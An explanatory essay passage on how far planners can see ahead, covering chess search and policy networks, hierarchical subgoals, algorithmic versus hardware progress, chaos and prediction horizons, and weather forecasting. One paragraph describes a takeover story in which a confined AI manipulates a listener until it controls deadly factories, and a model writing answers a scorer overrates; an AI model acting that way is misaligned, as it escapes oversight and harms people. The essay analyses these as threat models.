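Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of times the search has tried this move. After 100 visits, an untried move with a probability of 0.3 has a second term of 4.5, while one with a probability of 0.001 has 0.015. Since Q lies between −1 and 1, the search is sure to try the more likely move soon and may never try the other. If the search finds a strong reply to a likely move, that move's Q falls and the search shifts to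 alternatives.

If the policy leaves about three moves per position worth examining, then by the depth formula a search of 80,000 positions reaches a depth of about 10 plies. Ideal alpha-beta pruning, which leaves 5.9 options per position, needs about 50 million positions to reach the same depth. A good policy can therefore deepen a search as much as making the computer several hundred times faster.

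The saving depends on the policy giving the right move enough probability. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a strong chess network further. The puzzles it newly solved were ones where it had already ranked the winning move second or third. It solved none where it had originally given the solution less than about a 5 per cent chance.

### AlphaZero, and chess without search

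With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also gained more from extra thinking time, so its better evaluation of positions made further search more valuable.

AlphaZero and Stockfish had unequal computing power in the match. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, and Stockfish on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. AlphaZero also needed far more arithmetic per position, because it used a large neural network where Stockfish added up handmade features. The result shows that better evaluation can make up for examining 875 times fewer positions, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero used less computation overall.

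Both designs have since improved. Stockfish adopted a small, fast network as its evaluation function. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, adopted a new network design described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). *Chessformer* reports that Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with the new design than with an older network of about the same size. Leela later beat Stockfish in the final of one major computer tournament and won two others, though Stockfish is still generally considered the strongest program.

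Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The program plays whichever legal move the network scores highest.

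This program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap: people resign lost positions that programs would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish its occasional blunders more severely. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call such networks master strength, because nobody has tested them in slow games. There is little evidence from outside fast online games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one network beat a single player, rated a little over 2100, by 5–0.

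A score for each position is enough to find a good move, but it doesn't keep a player to one plan, so the program had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all scored close to 100 per cent, it might start towards one checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

Later chess networks play better with much less compute. One by Monroe and colleagues is rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, and it uses 7.6 billion operations per move instead of 427 billion, about a fifty-sixth as many. This is a large gain in solution quality, and some of it comes from representing the board in a way that suits how chess pieces move.

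Such networks may do some look-ahead internally. Researchers have found signs of future moves inside Leela's networks, though *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a network's learned preferences can override the results of its look-ahead.

Explicit search still adds a great deal. Braun trained a small network for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, then measured its strength with different amounts of search:

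| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

A hundred searches correct most of the network's worst misjudgements. After that, each doubling adds less, with gains falling towards the 30 to 60 points seen in stronger programs.

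### Planning in larger units

People usually plan a long journey by choosing the towns to pass through, not every footstep, and work out each stretch when they come to it. Suppose the firm's board makes a decision every quarter, with three options each time. Over ten years it makes 40 decisions, so there are 3^40 possible plans, or about 12 billion billion.

The board could instead choose one goal for each year, such as opening a second factory, from three candidates and leave the quarterly decisions until later. There are only 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of annual goals. Once the board has picked a sequence, it examines 81 ways of spending the four quarters of each year, or 810 over the decade. In total, it examines fewer than 60,000 possibilities.

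In general, suppose that a plan has d steps with b options at each, that subgoals lie k steps apart, and that the planner has b candidates for each subgoal. The cost falls from b^d to about

b^(d/k) + (d/k) × b^k

The first term is the computation needed to choose the subgoals, and the second is the computation needed to fill in the steps between them. For long plans, the second term becomes minor and the total approaches b^(d/k).

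Larger planning units also make speed more useful. When each step has three options, a machine a thousand times faster can plan about 6.3 steps further. That is about a year and a half for a board that plans quarter by quarter, and more than six years for one that plans in annual goals.

If the planner already knows which subgoals to pass through, the number of possibilities it must search can stop growing exponentially with the length of the plan. Each further year then adds 81 possibilities instead of multiplying the total. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that, under certain assumptions, several levels of subgoals can reduce a search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

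Abstraction can reduce search by splitting a problem into parts. Bergmann and Wilke illustrate this in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* with a counter that must go from 0 to 8 one unit at a time, while many other actions are also possible. Calling 0 to 3 "low", 4 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 11 "high" creates a subgoal at 4. With ten possible actions at each step, the planner then needs two searches of 10,000 sequences instead of one of 100 million. The most demanding assumption is that the planner can solve each part without disturbing the others.

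Bergmann and Wilke chose this example because leaving out details, a common way to simplify problems, fails on it. The counter's value is the only fact in the problem, so leaving it out leaves nothing to plan. Somebody has to supply the categories "low", "medium" and "high". In a business, finding a useful category such as "loyal customer" may take years of experience.

Good evaluation and good subgoals both reduce search, so their benefits partly overlap. In a small maze, *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) reports that the best single subgoal cut the number of squares a search visited from 28 to 13. The saving was modest because the search already used the distance to the exit as a guide. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) explains that adding larger units to a planner's existing actions shortens the plan but gives the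 planner more options at each step. This trade-off helps an unguided search a lot, but helps less when the search is already well guided.

Badly chosen subgoals can be worse than none. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Backstrom and Jonsson, 1995) constructs a problem that works like a stack of paired switches, all initially off. The goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair. In every pair above the lowest, one switch can move only while both switches in the pair directly below are off, and the other only while both are on.

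With ten pairs, the shortest plan takes 20 moves. The first ten go down the stack, turning on the switches that need those below them to be off, and the last ten go back up, turning on the rest. A planner that starts with the switch that needs those below it to be on must turn on the whole stack beneath it, then turn everything there off again before it can turn on the other switch in the pair. This repeats at every level, so the plan grows to 2,046 moves. Two published programs that create subgoals automatically could not tell the good order from the bad one, though an ordinary planner with a simple rule of thumb solves the problem quickly.

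A board can make a similar mistake. If it aims for market share one year and profit margins the next, it may cut prices to win customers and then lose them by raising prices again. A board with annual goals can also overlook good plans, such as an investment that misses the targets for two years and pays off in the third.

### New programs on old machines

Running a new chess program on an old computer shows how much progress has come from better methods. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post by Hippke, estimates that a modern version of Stockfish on a 1994 desktop computer would play at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimates that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by about a hundredfold, a gain equal to about ten years of hardware progress. According to the follow-up post *A closer look at chess scalings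 (into the past)*, Stockfish 8's rating drops from about 3,400 to about 3,000 when it has only the compute of a 1997 home computer.

Running an old chess program on a new machine tests something different from running a new program on an old machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for doing both, because the results could differ widely. In his illustration, a new program might beat an old one with 1 per cent of the old machine's compute, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to keep up. This gap would arise if much of the developers' effort had gone into adapting programs to larger machines. Rating lists rarely include the data needed to check this. A search of one large list, reported in *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found no old program tested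 on modern hardware.

In 2020, Fichte and colleagues compared old and new programs for solving logic problems, the kind of program that produced Rintanen's 85-step airport plan. New programs on twenty-year-old computers did better than old programs on new computers.

These results don't divide progress into fixed shares for algorithms and hardware, because many new methods work only on new hardware. Hippke found that chess programs built on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than traditional ones do. No one could have trained AlphaZero on the hardware of 1994, so its strength comes from both better algorithms and faster machines.

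Language models depend on scale even more. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who recalled that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. After GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, he knew he could use such a computer to train a larger model that would do better on many practical tasks. He said better algorithms were no longer necessary for the time being, though still a bonus.

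### Compute spent in training or at the moment of decision

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a better network or to search longer with a worse one. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. This held until the program was evaluating only a single position.

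Jones was surprised that it took so little training compute to replace search, and suggested on reflection that search during play has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

The better choice therefore depends on how often the system will be used. If training uses as much compute as searching for a million moves, ten times as much training uses an extra nine million moves' worth. It also saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search on every later move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 million moves. A chess program on a popular website soon makes that many. A company board choosing a ten-year strategy has only one decision to make, so it should use its compute on that decision, preferably with a model that someone else has paid to train.

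*Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer a problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways for a language model to use it, including writing multiple answers, reasoning for longer, and searching over partial solutions. One simple method, called best-of-N, generates N answers and keeps the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. Its returns diminish quickly as N grows. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 answers scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 scores 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.2 above.

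*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) improves on this by estimating how good the best continuation of each partial answer is likely to be, then spending the remaining compute on the most promising partial answers. Its answers scored higher than those from best-of-N for the same compute. AlphaZero also directs its search by estimating how each line will end. However, a model can write an answer that the scorer overrates, so higher scores may not mean better answers.

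Without search or written reasoning, a network can take only a limited number of steps before it answers, because a single pass goes through a fixed number of layers that run one after another. Ruoss and colleagues found that, with the total number of parameters held constant, adding layers stopped helping at around 16. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) mentions newer designs that let a model take more steps in sequence without putting them into words.

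### Whether quality is only hardware bought earlier

If good judgement comes from training, solution quality may simply be computation done in advance, as Barak and Edelman suggested. Chess supports this objection. Producing the Stockfish estimates used to train the searchless network would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's chips just to generate its practice games.

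The objection matters most if the compute needed for training grows exponentially, as it does for search. It did in Jones's experiments, where each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points until play became perfect, and adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. At that rate, a 9×9 board needs more than 100,000 times as much compute as a 3×3 board.

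*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) disputes a general form of this argument, which holds that an AI that invests its gains in improving itself will soon stall if performance grows only with the logarithm of computing power. Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, cites the evolution of the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but can do far more. Human ancestors evolved better "algorithms" over five million years without needing brains a hundred times larger.

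Natural selection is evolution's counterpart to training, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that each advance took evolution ten times as long as the one before. He also pointed out that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, more efficient brains would have shrunk to save energy. They grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

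Yudkowsky conceded that comparing humans with chimpanzees shows little about the effect of brain size alone, because he attributed most of the difference between the species to algorithms. Difficult childbirth may also have limited head size. And people greatly outnumber chimpanzees and share what they learn, so the Moon landing doesn't measure the power of one brain.

His reply is evidence against the claim that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is weaker evidence about foresight, because much of people's advantage in long-term planning comes from writing, calendars and institutions, and because a fourfold difference between two species fits many different curves.

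Experiments that change only the method give more direct evidence. Monroe and colleagues trained networks on the same data with different ways of representing the board. Their best design performed as well as the simplest one while using about 60 per cent of the parameters and compute. Hardware can't explain that saving, because the better design used less compute. But the saving is small compared with the increase in compute from one generation of AI systems to the next.

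### When a faster algorithm hardly helps

A better algorithm extends a plan only if its advantage is large at the problem sizes the planner faces. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n^2 steps, and after decades of failing to improve the exponent, many researchers assumed that nobody could. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduced the exponent slightly, to 1.9992.

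The same paper lowers the running-time exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, a basic planning problem, from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. A separate paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed the same month.

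This is a major result for theorists because it overturns two assumptions on which many other results rested, but the practical saving is tiny. For 3SUM with a billion numbers, the new exponent divides the work by a billion to the power of 0.0008, or about 1.017, a saving of less than 2 per cent. Halving the work would take a list of about 10 to the power of 376 numbers. For shortest routes among a billion points, the saving is about 1 per cent. These figures all ignore constant factors, which could easily make the new method slower than the old one.

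When the work grows exponentially with the length of a plan, the base of the exponential (the number raised to a power) matters most. Checking every assignment of n true-or-false variables to see whether any satisfies a logical formula takes about 2^n steps, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that no known algorithm achieves even 1.99999^n in general. Such an algorithm would be a major theoretical advance, but it would let a planner handle only 0.0007 per cent more variables in the same time. Cutting the moves considered in each chess position from 5.9 to three lets a program search about 60 per cent deeper in the same time, but there is no proof that the discarded moves were bad.

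The new algorithm for 3SUM and shortest routes may be improved further, as matrix multiplication was. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent for multiplying matrices from 3 to about 2.81, and later work has brought it below 2.372. Each improvement to the new algorithm would carry over to the many other problems that researchers have already linked to 3SUM and shortest routes.

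## Chaos and the limits of measurement

Faster hardware and better algorithms both help a planner use what it already knows. But any forecast starts from measurements of the present, and every measurement is slightly wrong. Often a small error stays small. If a chart misplaces a harbour by a metre, a ship that steers by it arrives about a metre off. In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially, even when the system follows fixed rules with no randomness. If an error doubles every day, one millimetre becomes about a metre after ten days and about a kilometre after twenty.

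### The horizon formula

An error of size δ that grows at a steady rate λ reaches δ × e^(λt) after a time t, where e is about 2.718. The forecast stops being useful when this exceeds the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives the standard estimate, which appears in Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues' *Predictability*, a review of the physics:

horizon = (1 / error-growth rate) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

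Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the *error-growth rate*, or Lyapunov exponent, is how fast a small error multiplies. If the forecaster tolerates errors as large as the system's normal variation, the formula gives roughly the prediction horizon, because beyond that point the long-run average is just as accurate as a forecast.

Suppose a rescue team is tracking a raft on a turbulent river. The team knows the raft's position to within 10 centimetres and can tolerate an error of 10 metres, and its errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per minute. The tolerated error is 100 times the initial one, so the horizon is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, divided by 0.5, or 9.2 minutes. If the team knew the position to within a centimetre, the horizon would be 13.8 minutes. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 4.6 minutes, much as each tenfold increase in speed adds a fixed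 number of plies to a chess search. Halving the growth rate would double the horizon, but the team can't change that rate because it depends on the river.

### Guinn's map and three moving bodies

The second half of Guinn's argument in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* depends on this logarithm. His first example is a rule in which each value is the square of the previous one, minus 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the values run −1.65, 0.82, −1.22, −0.40 and never settle into a repeating pattern. Guinn treats them as an object's positions in metres at one-second intervals.

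Squaring a number multiplies a small error in it by about twice the number's size. An error therefore more than triples when the object is at −1.65 but shrinks slightly at −0.40. Over the first five steps, the error grows about elevenfold.

Guinn ran the rule again from a starting point one ten-billionth of a metre away, about the width of an atom, and recorded when the two runs differed by more than 50 per cent. He then repeated this with starting points closer together, down to about the Planck length, which he takes as the smallest distance anyone could ever measure. He did the same for three bodies that attract one another by gravity.

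| Error in the starting position | Horizon of the map | Horizon of the three bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 metres (an atom) | 49 steps | 1,865 seconds |
| 10^−16 metres | 74 steps | – |
| 10^−35 metres (about the Planck length) | about 154 steps | 10,394 seconds |

Measuring a million times more precisely adds 25 steps to the map's horizon. Dividing the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, by 25 gives an error-growth rate of about 0.55 per step, which means a typical error grows by nearly three-quarters at each step. At that rate, the horizon in the last row should be 153 steps, almost exactly what Guinn found. For the three bodies, the finest possible measurement extends the horizon from about half an hour to just under three hours.

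Errors grow at vastly different rates in different chaotic systems, so the examples don't support Guinn's general conclusion that accurate predictions on the human scale may be impossible beyond a few minutes, hours or days, however intelligent the forecaster. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that errors grow by a factor of e in less than a second for chaotic activity in brain cells, but probably take more than 100,000 years to do so for the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about 14 such periods, which is under 14 seconds for the brain cells and probably more than a million years for the mantle. The orbits of the planets are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them grow so slowly that astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead.

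### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, worked out a similar limit for an idealised pinball table. Three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, stand 5 centimetres apart. The ball bounces between them without friction, and the player wants to keep it there for as long as possible.

If the ball strikes a disk slightly to one side of where the player intended, it meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles this difference in angle, and the ball drifts further off course as it crosses to the next disk. The error at the next disk is therefore at least

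2 × gap between disks / radius of a disk = 2 × 5 / 2 = 5

times as large as before. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the size of an atom has become 2.4 centimetres, which is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk may miss it altogether.

The player can't avoid this by aiming more precisely. Quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed and direction less certain as its position becomes more certain, and the extra uncertainty spoils the forecast after about as many bounces. With a launcher accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, the ball becomes unpredictable by the fifth bounce, so making the launcher 100,000 times more accurate extends the forecast by only about seven bounces. Heninger thinks an AI with better cameras and machining might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but neither could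 predict it much beyond 12.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even an intelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory would have to obey the laws of physics, and so might have little advantage over people at some tasks. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nothing could do it well, like predicting a pinball's path. Chess falls between these extremes, so machines could become much better at it than people. Wherever success requires predicting chaotic motion, extra intelligence helps less and less, and eventually not at all.

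AI Impacts applies this to a story sometimes told about dangerous AI. A confined system says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with the system in control of deadly factories. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point the outcome would depend on chaotic details. AI Impacts also argues that an AI couldn't reliably manipulate people by testing messages on simulations of their brains. Where a brain's activity is chaotic, even the most accurate simulation would stop matching it within about a second.

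This is a strong argument against plans that need a long series of exact predictions, but a much weaker one against ordinary persuasion. Persuasion relies on habits and wishes that many people share, and a persuader can know these without simulating anyone's brain.

### What better measurement leaves out

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) lists three abilities a perfect forecaster would need: unlimited computation, a perfect model of how the system changes, and perfect observation of its present state. In the examples of Guinn's map and Heninger's pinball table, the forecaster has the first two and only the third is limited, while the firm planning its next ten years has none of the three.

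In both examples, running the equations takes little computation. Each step of Guinn's map takes one multiplication and one subtraction, so a laptop can finish all 154 steps in far less than a thousandth of a second, and a faster machine would not extend the forecast. Computing matters only because of rounding. Most programs store about 16 significant digits, and a rounding error of that size ruins a run after about 74 steps even if the starting value is exactly 0.5. Each step loses about a quarter of a digit of accuracy, so a run of 1,000 steps needs about 250 digits, which a laptop can still handle easily. In a full chess search, by contrast, each additional ply multiplies the work.

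The two examples therefore show how far foresight can reach with data of a given quality. They don't show whether speed or method matters more when the data are good enough, but method can matter a great deal. On simple simulated systems, learned forecasting models have stayed accurate for up to two dozen periods, each the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e. This is well beyond the reach of classical methods. Over two dozen periods an error grows about 26-billion-fold, so such forecasts also need almost exact data, which a simulation can provide.

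Frigg and colleagues tested what happens when the model is slightly wrong. Their example is a pond in which the number of fish in each generation depends on the number in the one before. The forecaster predicts each generation from the last with a rule that is off by at most 0.5% of a full pond. They took 1,024 slightly different starting values, to allow for errors in counting the fish, and ran them all under both the true rule and the forecaster's rule. The two sets of predictions overlapped fairly well after four generations. After eight they hardly overlapped, and the forecaster was giving high probabilities to things that didn't happen.

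The true rule still produced reliable probabilities from the same imperfect counts. Frigg and colleagues concluded that model errors limit prediction more than chaos does, because a forecaster can allow for uncertain measurements by giving probabilities but has no comparable remedy for a wrong model.

If a planner's equation is even slightly wrong, more exact measurement lengthens the horizon only up to a point, and after that only a better equation helps. For example, if a planner using Guinn's map uses 1.9000001 for the constant instead of 1.9, every step adds an error of a ten-millionth of a metre, and the forecast fails after roughly 35 steps however exactly the planner knows the starting point. *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, a summary from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, describes the same effect in the logistic map, of which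 Guinn's map is a rescaled version.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that model errors can ruin a forecast but deny that they usually do. Climate scientists routinely adjust their models, and most small adjustments make little difference to the results. Leaving out a whole process can matter far more. A model that lacked the chemical reactions on polar clouds could not have predicted the hole in the ozone layer, whatever its starting conditions. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check each case separately.

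The fish pond example fits this more modest view. Errors in that rule double each generation on average, so the horizon formula predicts that an error of 0.005 will grow to span the whole scale in about eight generations, which is when the forecasts failed. The model error harmed the forecasts about as much as a measurement error of the same size would have, and it would have taken longer to do so in a system where errors grow more slowly.

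The formula can be too optimistic, because it implies that good enough measurement could extend a forecast to any length. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is false for some fluids with whirls of many sizes. Errors in the smallest whirls grow fastest, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the last, and the total approaches a fixed limit, about two weeks for weather.

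### Lawrence on computing and uncertainty

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a broader claim that covers models as well as measurements. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes his argument and replies to it. Lawrence reasoned that any planner must use a simplified model, because simulating a complex world exactly takes too much computation. Simplifying introduces errors, which accumulate as the forecast reaches further ahead. Beyond some point, in Lawrence's words, "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates."

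This is clearly right about Guinn's map. If a planner knows the start only to within an atom's width, no computer can predict where the object will be at step 200. But Lawrence also wrote that reducing the uncertainty in a model takes exponentially more computation, which implies that computation helps, though slowly. His argument therefore combines a fixed limit set by the data with a computing requirement that a planner can meet.

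The amount of computation a forecast needs also depends on how the system is simplified. Nobody could track every molecule in a steam engine, but an engineer who describes the steam by its temperature and pressure can predict what the engine will do. Finding such a description improves solution quality, and the forecast may then need less computation. Lawrence tended to agree with Bostrom that the ceiling on machine intelligence is far above the human level.

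### Whether the argument proves too much

Many critics reply that arguments from chaos would rule out human achievements too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the world is chaotic.
2. Planning requires prediction.
3. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
4. So a superintelligent machine could not plan much better than people do.

The first three premises apply to people as well as machines. Someone in 1500 could have used them to argue that later generations would never plan much better than people did then, yet in 1961 the United States set out to land people on the Moon by the end of the decade, and succeeded. Since the premises were as true in 1500 as they are now, they establish the conclusion only with the further premise that people today are already close to the limit.

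The reply doesn't remove the limits on particular predictions. Heninger's 12-bounce limit applies to people and machines alike, and he never suggested otherwise. He also considered the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others. He answered that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them, which keeps it away from the disks where its motion is chaotic. This explains how skill is possible, but it also means that the 12-bounce limit doesn't cap a player's score.

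*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* observes that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't show that people are near them. Some subjects have regularities that people can't use until someone finds the right theory or data. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork before modern meteorology, and by 2015 software could use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

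Such examples show that people had missed some regularities, but not how many remain. The same paper mentions a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If such small chance events can change the course of a century, some long-range political forecasts are impossible for any intelligence. The reply therefore shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the question. Those who think people are near the limit have to show it for each subject, as Heninger did for a very simple one, while those who expect large gains have to find the regularities that people have missed.

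### Predictable averages and ranges

A system's average or range may be predictable even when its exact path is not. A casino can't predict a spin of the roulette wheel, but on average it keeps about 2.7 per cent of the money staked on a single-zero wheel. It can expect to win about £27,000 from a million £1 bets on red, and the result will almost certainly be between £24,000 and £30,000. Such predictable income lets the casino plan a new building years ahead.

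Guinn anticipated part of this reply. The values of his map always stay between −2 and 2, but he pointed out that even a crude measurement would reveal this, so more exact ones add almost nothing. He is right about measurement, but the range can be narrowed a little further by algebra alone. A square is never negative, so no value can fall below −1.9, and since 1.9 squared is 3.61, none of the values that follow can rise above 1.71.

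Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people can. They say this fails in systems whose statistics change unpredictably over time, and in systems that can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour depending on small differences at the start. For example, a firm's sales may vary around a steady average for years until a rival's invention changes that average, and the old statistics would then mislead the board. If the average holds, the board can still compare options such as a lease and a purchase beyond its prediction horizon.

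### Plans that don't need the details

A planner can also choose plans that work however the unpredictable details turn out. Suppose a new technology is as likely to succeed as to fail, and the board can build either a specialised factory that earns £10 million if the technology succeeds and nothing if it fails, or a general-purpose one that earns £6 million either way. The specialised factory earns £5 million on average, so the board should build the general-purpose one, and it can decide this without predicting whether the technology will succeed.

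A board that could foresee the outcome would build whichever factory suited it and earn £8 million on average, £3 million more than the specialised factory earns. The flexible plan recovers £1 million of that difference, so not knowing the outcome still costs £2 million.

AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent designer will tend to prefer less chaotic arrangements because they make later planning easier. For example, engineers put moving parts on tracks, and city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. AI Impacts lists this as one reason its argument about ceilings may be weaker than it first appears. Other reasons are that many important systems have too many variables for anyone to easily prove they are chaotic, that people can sometimes redesign a chaotic system so that the chaos no longer matters, and that in some cases they can steer it while it runs.

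This is the most effective reply to the claim that chaos keeps machines close to the human level, because it holds even if every limit on prediction is real. It requires only that some good plans don't depend on what nobody can predict. A more capable planner could find reliable plans that people have overlooked, or notice that a plan depends on a detail nobody can know. The reply fails when the outcome depends entirely on the unpredictable detail, as when a gambler bets on a single spin of a roulette wheel. It is also weaker when every safe option is poor. For example, a firm whose only product relies on the new technology can't fall back on a general-purpose factory.

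## Weather forecasting as a test of computing power against method

Guinn's map and Heninger's pinball table are idealised. The weather is a real chaotic system, and forecasters have predicted it every day for decades with ever faster computers, better methods and more measurements. They check each forecast against what happened, so there is a long record of how their ability to predict the weather has improved.

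### How a physical model makes a forecast

A physical forecast model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, pressure, temperature and moisture in each one. It uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the values in each box will change over the next few minutes, given the values in the neighbouring boxes. It then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the day of the forecast. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes the model then in use at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). That model covered the globe with two million columns of air about 16 kilometres apart and moved forward ten minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps.

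Most thunderclouds are smaller than such a box, so the model can't calculate their motion directly and uses a simplified rule for their average effect. A finer grid replaces some of these simplified rules with direct calculation but requires more computation. Halving the distance between columns gives four times as many columns. The time step usually has to halve too, because the calculation can become unstable if waves in the air cross more than about one box per step. Together these changes multiply the computation by eight, or by 16 if the number of layers also doubles.

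The compute needed for a forecast grows with at least the cube of the grid's fineness, so a machine a million times faster allows a grid at most a hundred times finer. On the same grid, a twenty-day forecast takes only twice as much compute as a ten-day one, so the work doesn't grow exponentially as it does in a full chess search.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the German physical model ICON at grid spacings of 20 and 2.5 kilometres, with time steps of 36 and 4.5 seconds. Each three-day forecast took 58 processor-core hours on the coarser grid and about 260,000 on the finer one. That is about 4,500 times as much compute, compared with the 512 times expected from the cube rule for a grid eight times finer.

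Many processors can share the columns, but they must compute the time steps one after another. A ten-day forecast with 4.5-second steps has 192,000 of them. To finish it in two and a half hours, the computer must complete each step in less than a twentieth of a second, however many processors it has.

### Why speed matters up to a deadline

In 1950 a group from Princeton made the first weather forecasts by computer. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the group could test the method only on weather that had already happened. A modest gain in speed made the forecasts usable, and the first real-time computer forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954.

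Beyond that threshold, finishing sooner adds little. By 2015, ECMWF took about two and a half hours, twice a day, to run its main forecast and 50 others. A machine that did the same work in a second would give users only about two and a half hours' more notice of weather up to ten days away.

Forecasting centres have used faster hardware for finer grids, more complete physics and larger *ensembles*. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states, all consistent with the measurements. If it rains in 40 of 50 forecasts, the chance of rain is roughly 80 per cent.

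### A day gained per decade

Forecasters often score a model on air pressure about five kilometres up, which shows where large weather systems are. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average, and call the forecast useful while the correlation stays above 60 per cent. How far ahead a forecast stays useful is close to the prediction horizon. A forecast that varies as much as the real weather has a smaller squared error than a forecast of the seasonal average whenever the correlation is above 50 per cent.

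Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts had gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day one in 2005. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the useful range at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. Meanwhile, computing power grew about tenfold every five years, so each extra day of foresight came with a hundredfold increase in compute. This matches Guinn's prediction that foresight would grow linearly while computing grew exponentially.

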